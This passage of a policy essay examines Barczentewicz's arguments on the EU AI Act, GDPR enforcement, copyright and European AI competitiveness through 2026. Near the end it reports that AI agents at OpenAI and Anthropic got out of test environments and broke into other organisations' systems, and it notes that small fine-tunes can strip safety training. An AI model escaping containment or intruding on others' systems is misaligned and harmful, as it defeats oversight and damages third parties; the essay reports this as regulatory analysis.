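The post's own example of a well-tested law is copyright. Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer copied her book to train a model. Any infringement in the copying happened before anyone used the model, and the model may never reproduce a page of the book. To bring a claim, she needs to know what the developer trained it on. The Act's rule requiring a training summary helps copyright law work here by giving her a starting point, though the summary may be too general to name her book.

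Discrimination is harder to detect. A job applicant whom a biased model ranks low usually sees only a rejection letter. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but an applicant who can't see how the model treated anyone else may have no such facts. Stronger rights to information in some existing laws could solve this, but they would be of limited use if the employer had no information about the model to pass on.

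Other harms have no single victim. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* lists the systemic risks of general-purpose AI as including the centralisation of power in a few companies and the disruption of society, for which nobody can sue. Competition law is the obvious remedy for the concentration of economic power, and ICLE addressed it in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, which Manne and Auer (2024) wrote to the Commission without Barczentewicz.

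Manne and Auer warned the Commission against hasty intervention. Regulators feared a feedback loop in which a large company collects data, improves its product, attracts more users and so collects more data, until no newcomer can compete. If this loop were decisive, Google and Meta should have dominated generative AI, but OpenAI had the most successful chatbot despite having access to far less data. Manne and Auer added that treating better products as a barrier to entry would mean treating competition as the problem.

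This is good evidence that data alone did not decide the market in early 2024, but weaker evidence that the newcomers were independent of the large companies. A commentary quoted in the ICLE comments put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49 per cent and Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $4 billion, and argued that the owners of computing power also dominated the development of models. In July Stout co-wrote a similar submission to the US Justice Department, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024). Barczentewicz was not an author of either document, so neither is evidence of his own views on competition.

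Harm-specific law can prevent harm, which is a good reply to the charge that it always comes too late. A government that fears engineered viruses can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, whatever software the customer used to design the sequence. This works when a dangerous use depends on something that few companies supply. It works less well against malicious code, which someone can write with a model and an ordinary computer. Direct misuse of that kind remains the best justification for duties on model developers.

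### The March 2024 statement

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. In a short statement that ICLE (2024) issued that month, Barczentewicz criticised the Act for focusing on restraining AI and doing very little to support European developers. But he found it "difficult to say" whether the Act would have much effect overall, good or bad. Its effect would depend on implementing rules that nobody had written yet, and he had some hope that the result would be friendlier to innovation than the text suggested.

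This verdict is much more cautious than the claim that the EU's model rules harm European innovation. Barczentewicz does not mention those rules in the statement, and he leaves open even the effect of the Act as a whole. The verdict is also milder than the 2023 filing, in which he and his co-authors predicted that Parliament's amendments would all but ban open-source access to generative models. The text had changed since then, which may explain part of the difference. ICLE's *Spotlight November 2025* (2025) was again more critical, listing the AI Act among significant barriers to American exports, but that was the organisation's position and not a statement by him.

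Human-rights groups had the opposite complaint. Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty International's adviser on AI, said in the press release *EU* that the Act offered only limited protection to marginalised people and lacked proper rules on accountability. Barczentewicz's statement did not discuss whether the Act protected people.

He was more definite about what the Act did not address. In his view, the greater danger to European developers came from "myopic enforcers" of privacy and copyright law who gave no serious weight to technological and economic growth. He thought legislators had missed the chance to settle these problems, on the false premise that existing laws were clear enough.

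Barczentewicz set out the privacy half of this claim in May 2025, when Meta was about to train AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without asking, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Those people have a right to object. Meta relied on legitimate interest and let people opt out. A German consumer group went to court to argue that Meta needed consent.

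In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz argued that a general consent requirement would amount to a ban on large language models. Developers train them on text from vast numbers of websites and cannot contact everyone the text mentions. People can also withdraw consent, and since developers could not yet cleanly remove one person's data from a trained model, they might have to delete the whole model.

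The argument is convincing for text from the open web, but less so for Meta, which can easily contact its own users. Privacy campaigners wanted consent to be required in such cases. Barczentewicz called this contradictory because the strictest rule would apply where people found it easiest to object, but a law can consistently demand more from a company that can do more. His better point was that Facebook posts often mention people who do not use Facebook, so Meta could not get everyone's consent either.

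*AI at Risk in the EU* (2025) also concluded that the way authorities interpret the GDPR, more than the regulation itself, might leave European companies behind in AI. But the strict reading has not generally prevailed. Technology platforms that stopped training on European data in 2024 resumed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025). In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

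These cases also involved American companies, because the GDPR applies to foreign firms that serve people in the EU. Privacy law can therefore explain a disadvantage specific to European firms only if it burdens them more, perhaps because they have no large home market outside the GDPR's reach where they can launch first.

Barczentewicz did not explain the copyright half of his claim in the statement. The Act gave developers of general-purpose models some copyright duties but did not change the underlying law, so he was right that legislators had put off the main decision. The Commission has since called for evidence on a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Stout and Colagnelo (2026) responded in June with *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*.

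His complaint about copyright is in tension with the February post, in which he and Stout cited copyright law as an example of a well-tested alternative to the AI Act. A month later he described copyright law as a threat to developers and denied that existing law was clear. He could consistently hold that laws should target specific harms and that legislators should update those laws for AI. But if existing laws are unclear when applied to AI, the EU has met part of the burden of proof that he and Stout placed on it. Privacy and copyright law can also stop a developer from training a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, so laws against specific harms may restrict model development more than the AI Act does.

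## 2025–2026: The model rules in force and his arguments tested

The Act's rules for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. No known text by Barczentewicz assesses how these rules work in practice. He has given two relevant podcast interviews, Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the EU’s AI Act* and *Can the GDPR be reformed?*, but their published summaries list the topics discussed rather than his opinions. In his newsletter, EU Tech Reg, he has mostly pursued his March 2024 claim that privacy enforcement is the greater danger to AI developers in Europe.

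### His case against privacy enforcement

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national privacy regulators act together, issued an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. In *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, Barczentewicz objected that the opinion listed many precautions with no assurance that they would be enough. He argued that a start-up could adopt all of them and still face a heavy fine a year or two later, and asked why a founder with a choice would not avoid the EU. He preferred "safe harbors", in which a regulator publicly commits not to act against companies that meet clear conditions.

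His complaint about privacy law resembles his first objection to the AI Act. In November 2024, a participant at an EDPB event suggested a test under which the GDPR would apply to a model even if it revealed personal data only very rarely. Barczentewicz (2024) replied in *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* that "the law of everything risks being the law of nothing".

He blames the regulators' incentives. They can impose huge fines for breaches of privacy, but they have no firm duty to consider the products that companies never build as a result. In *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, he proposed that regulators keep their powers of investigation but bring major cross-border cases before a new EU tribunal. Its members would include economists and generalist judges, and it would have to explain how it weighed privacy against interests such as free expression and innovation.

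He returned to this plan in early 2026 in *The Digital Omnibus Won’t Work Without Enforcement Reform*. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws with separate parts for the GDPR and the AI Act, in November 2025. Barczentewicz supported most of the GDPR changes but predicted that the same regulators would read the new wording as strictly as the old.

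His main evidence is a fine on WhatsApp, which the EDPB told Ireland's regulator to raise from a planned amount of about €30 million to €225 million. WhatsApp went to court in 2021, but the EU's highest court didn't rule until February 2026 that the company could challenge the EDPB's decision. The case shows that the courts are slow to check the EDPB, but not that anyone has abandoned an AI project. Barczentewicz also conceded that many entrepreneurs don't know about the risk, in which case it can't deter them.

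The tribunal might not remove the uncertainty either, because judges who weigh privacy against economic growth case by case could be harder to predict than regulators who always favour privacy. Safe harbours would address the problem more directly.

Specialists disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) supports Barczentewicz. It found that legal uncertainty had hindered European AI development, and welcomed the plan to state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can justify training. But *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said relying on legitimate interest was already a "reasonably robust assumption".

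### Did the Commission narrow the definition?

In 2024 Barczentewicz and Stout hoped that official guidelines would reassure developers of traditional software. The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025. They put four kinds of software outside it:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a spreadsheet by fixed rules;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote;
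- simple prediction, such as using last year's average sales as this year's forecast;
- some tools that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation.

The definition therefore excludes the school's postcode macro. It also excludes the recruitment website that warns applicants about a missing licence, if the website only applies a fixed rule. The Commission has given Barczentewicz the reassurance he wanted about the most persuasive examples from 2021.

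By contrast, the Commission named early medical expert systems for diagnosis as an example of AI, because they reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. Hospitals now know that such systems count as AI, though Barczentewicz and Stout would have preferred a different answer. They were right that the final text could cover software techniques dating from the 1960s.

The Commission's guidelines accept that methods such as linear regression can infer, but exclude some uses of them on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Yet Article 3(1) makes inference the test and has no exception for simple inference. Since the guidelines do not bind the courts, a lender that scores applicants with a regression can't safely assume that the Act doesn't apply.

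A company also needs to know whether its system is high-risk. The Act required the Commission to explain this by February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft until 23 June, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Barczentewicz's demand that businesses be able to tell what the Act covers is still only partly met.

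### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Commission issued separate guidelines on GPAI models in July 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reported that they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. The test is only indicative, so a model that just transcribes speech would not qualify, however large it is.

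In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguished companies that develop models from those that fine-tune them, build them into products or only use them. The distinction between developing and fine-tuning matters most because a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

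For example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A firm that trains it further on 1 billion tokens of legal documents uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original compute. To reach a third of the original compute, the firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, and few European businesses will come near that.

This rule spares small firms, but like compute tests generally, it can miss dangerous changes that take little compute. Researchers have undone much of a model's safety training with very little further training, so a firm could make a model considerably more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties.

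By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold for systemic risk, up from one or two in December 2023. The number must have grown since.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The test, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced in 2023 and may be far behind in 2026. Its provider has a good case for lighter treatment but has to spend time and money making it.

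### The Code of Practice as a safe harbour

The Act describes these duties only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice. More than 1,400 stakeholders took part, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter requires developers' web crawlers to respect instructions not to copy a site.

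A third chapter, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. Providers commit to writing a framework for managing such risks, testing their models, deciding in advance which risks are acceptable, and reporting serious incidents. They also have to say who inside the company oversees risks, who is responsible for managing them, who monitors them, and who checks that the controls work.

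Signing the Code has a practical benefit. WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) reported that the Commission would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that providers that do not sign would have a more complex task and might attract closer scrutiny, but noted that the Code does not remove all legal risk.

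This is close to what Barczentewicz wants from privacy regulators. The Commission published a list of measures and said it would judge signatories by it, whereas the EDPB listed precautions but remained free to find them insufficient. By the standard he set in his newsletter, the rules for models are better designed than the privacy enforcement he criticises, though they give signatories less assurance than a true safe harbour would.

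The Commission's initial list in August 2025 had 26 full signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The trade association CCIA called the Code a "disproportionate burden" in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

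So many signatures make it unlikely that developers found the Code unbearable. They are weaker evidence about its cost, because developers that did not sign faced closer scrutiny. Under the competition argument in the 2023 ICLE filing, large companies would also be expected to sign, since they can spread the expense over more sales. But several small European companies signed too, which is harder to explain with that argument.

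The Code left some questions open. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's section about responsibility for risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of three measures and provides a checklist for the first, which it found most in need of clarification. Companies now have a report explaining a code that itself explains the law, which supports Barczentewicz's general worry about predictability, although the firms affected are among the best able to pay for legal advice.

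### What the EU delayed and what it enforces

On 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed on the part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act. They moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) reported, they also gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a machine-detectable form.

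They did not change the timetable for models. The Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has therefore started to enforce its rules for models before its main rules for uses. A recruitment firm can already get documentation from the developer of its model, but the Act doesn't yet require the firm to test its own product for bias. If the risks come from how people use software, as Barczentewicz and Stout thought, the rules for uses should have come first.

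Critics on both sides disliked the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), whose author thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, argued that the postponement mainly helped large American companies and made the market less stable. Both agree that postponing the rules did not make them clearer.

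Enforcement against model providers is at an early stage. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discussed recent incidents in which AI agents caused trouble, some during testing. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how much of this conduct the Commission can punish.

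The incidents are also a fair test of Barczentewicz's preference for laws against specific harms. Hacking is already a crime, but criminal law usually requires intent, and it may be impossible to show that anyone intended these intrusions. Civil liability is the natural alternative, but the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, not companies whose networks an agent has entered.

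Existing law is thus incomplete in this case, contrary to what Barczentewicz and Stout supposed in 2024. But a better liability law might help the victims more than another duty on developers would. In 2023, the ICLE filing asked American officials to consider that kind of remedy.

### Has regulation held back European AI?

The clearest evidence of harm is that companies have released some AI products late in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 at the same regulator's request. It opened the assistant to British users that October and to EU users in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act.

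All these delays began before the AI Act's model rules applied, and the companies attributed them mainly to privacy or competition law. Some firms appear to have slowed other launches partly because of the AI Act, but it is hard to say how often, and companies have an interest in blaming laws they want to change.

The comparison with Britain supports Barczentewicz. Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU, so the difference in launch dates points to how regulators apply the law more than to its text. However, two products are a small sample, and the Digital Markets Act may have contributed to Meta's delay.

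Better data exist on the cost of privacy law. According to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change?*, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, has said that the GDPR makes data 20 per cent more expensive for EU firms than for American ones. The figure matches a 2024 study by the economists Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR took effect. The EU firms reduced data storage by 26 per cent and data processing by 15 per cent relative to the American ones. The study covers ordinary business computing before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much the GDPR hampers the training of language models.

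There is much less evidence about the AI Act itself. In 2022 the appliedAI Institute in Munich surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. Half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. These were forecasts about a draft, and worried companies may have been more likely to respond. A third expected to count as high-risk, so the survey mostly reflects fears about the high-risk rules, which the EU has now postponed.

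Draghi drew a similar distinction in a September 2025 speech reported by PYMNTS. He said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the Code and guidelines had clarified responsibilities. He was more worried about the next stage, which covers high-risk systems, and about legal uncertainty over training data. His view is close to Barczentewicz's position of March 2024 and gives little support to the idea that the model rules in particular have damaged European innovation.

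So far, copyright has led more visibly to lawsuits than to delayed products. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The ruling bears out Barczentewicz's warning that copyright law could threaten developers. Developers also face this risk in the United States, where Anthropic had agreed two months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

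Many analysts think that regulation is a secondary cause of Europe's weakness in AI. Bruegel judged regulation unlikely to be the main factor, since companies named uncertainty, a lack of skills, trouble raising money and divisions between national markets as greater barriers to investment. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also doubted that simpler digital laws would be enough, though it noted that uneven enforcement of the GDPR limits innovation across borders, a complaint Barczentewicz also makes. A Spanish study, Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), concluded that delaying the AI Act would not provide the scale and capital that Europe lacks.

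Even some opponents of the Act accept this. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who now works in venture capital, called the Act a "dog's dinner" in September 2026. But he thought Europe's problem was capital and a fragmented market, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*.

The gap also predates the model rules. American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and European ones produced three, according to Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters put about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving a tenth for the rest of the world. In September 2025, a month after the rules began to apply, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up. Anthropic, which has the same duties when it sells its models in the EU, raised $13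 billion that month.
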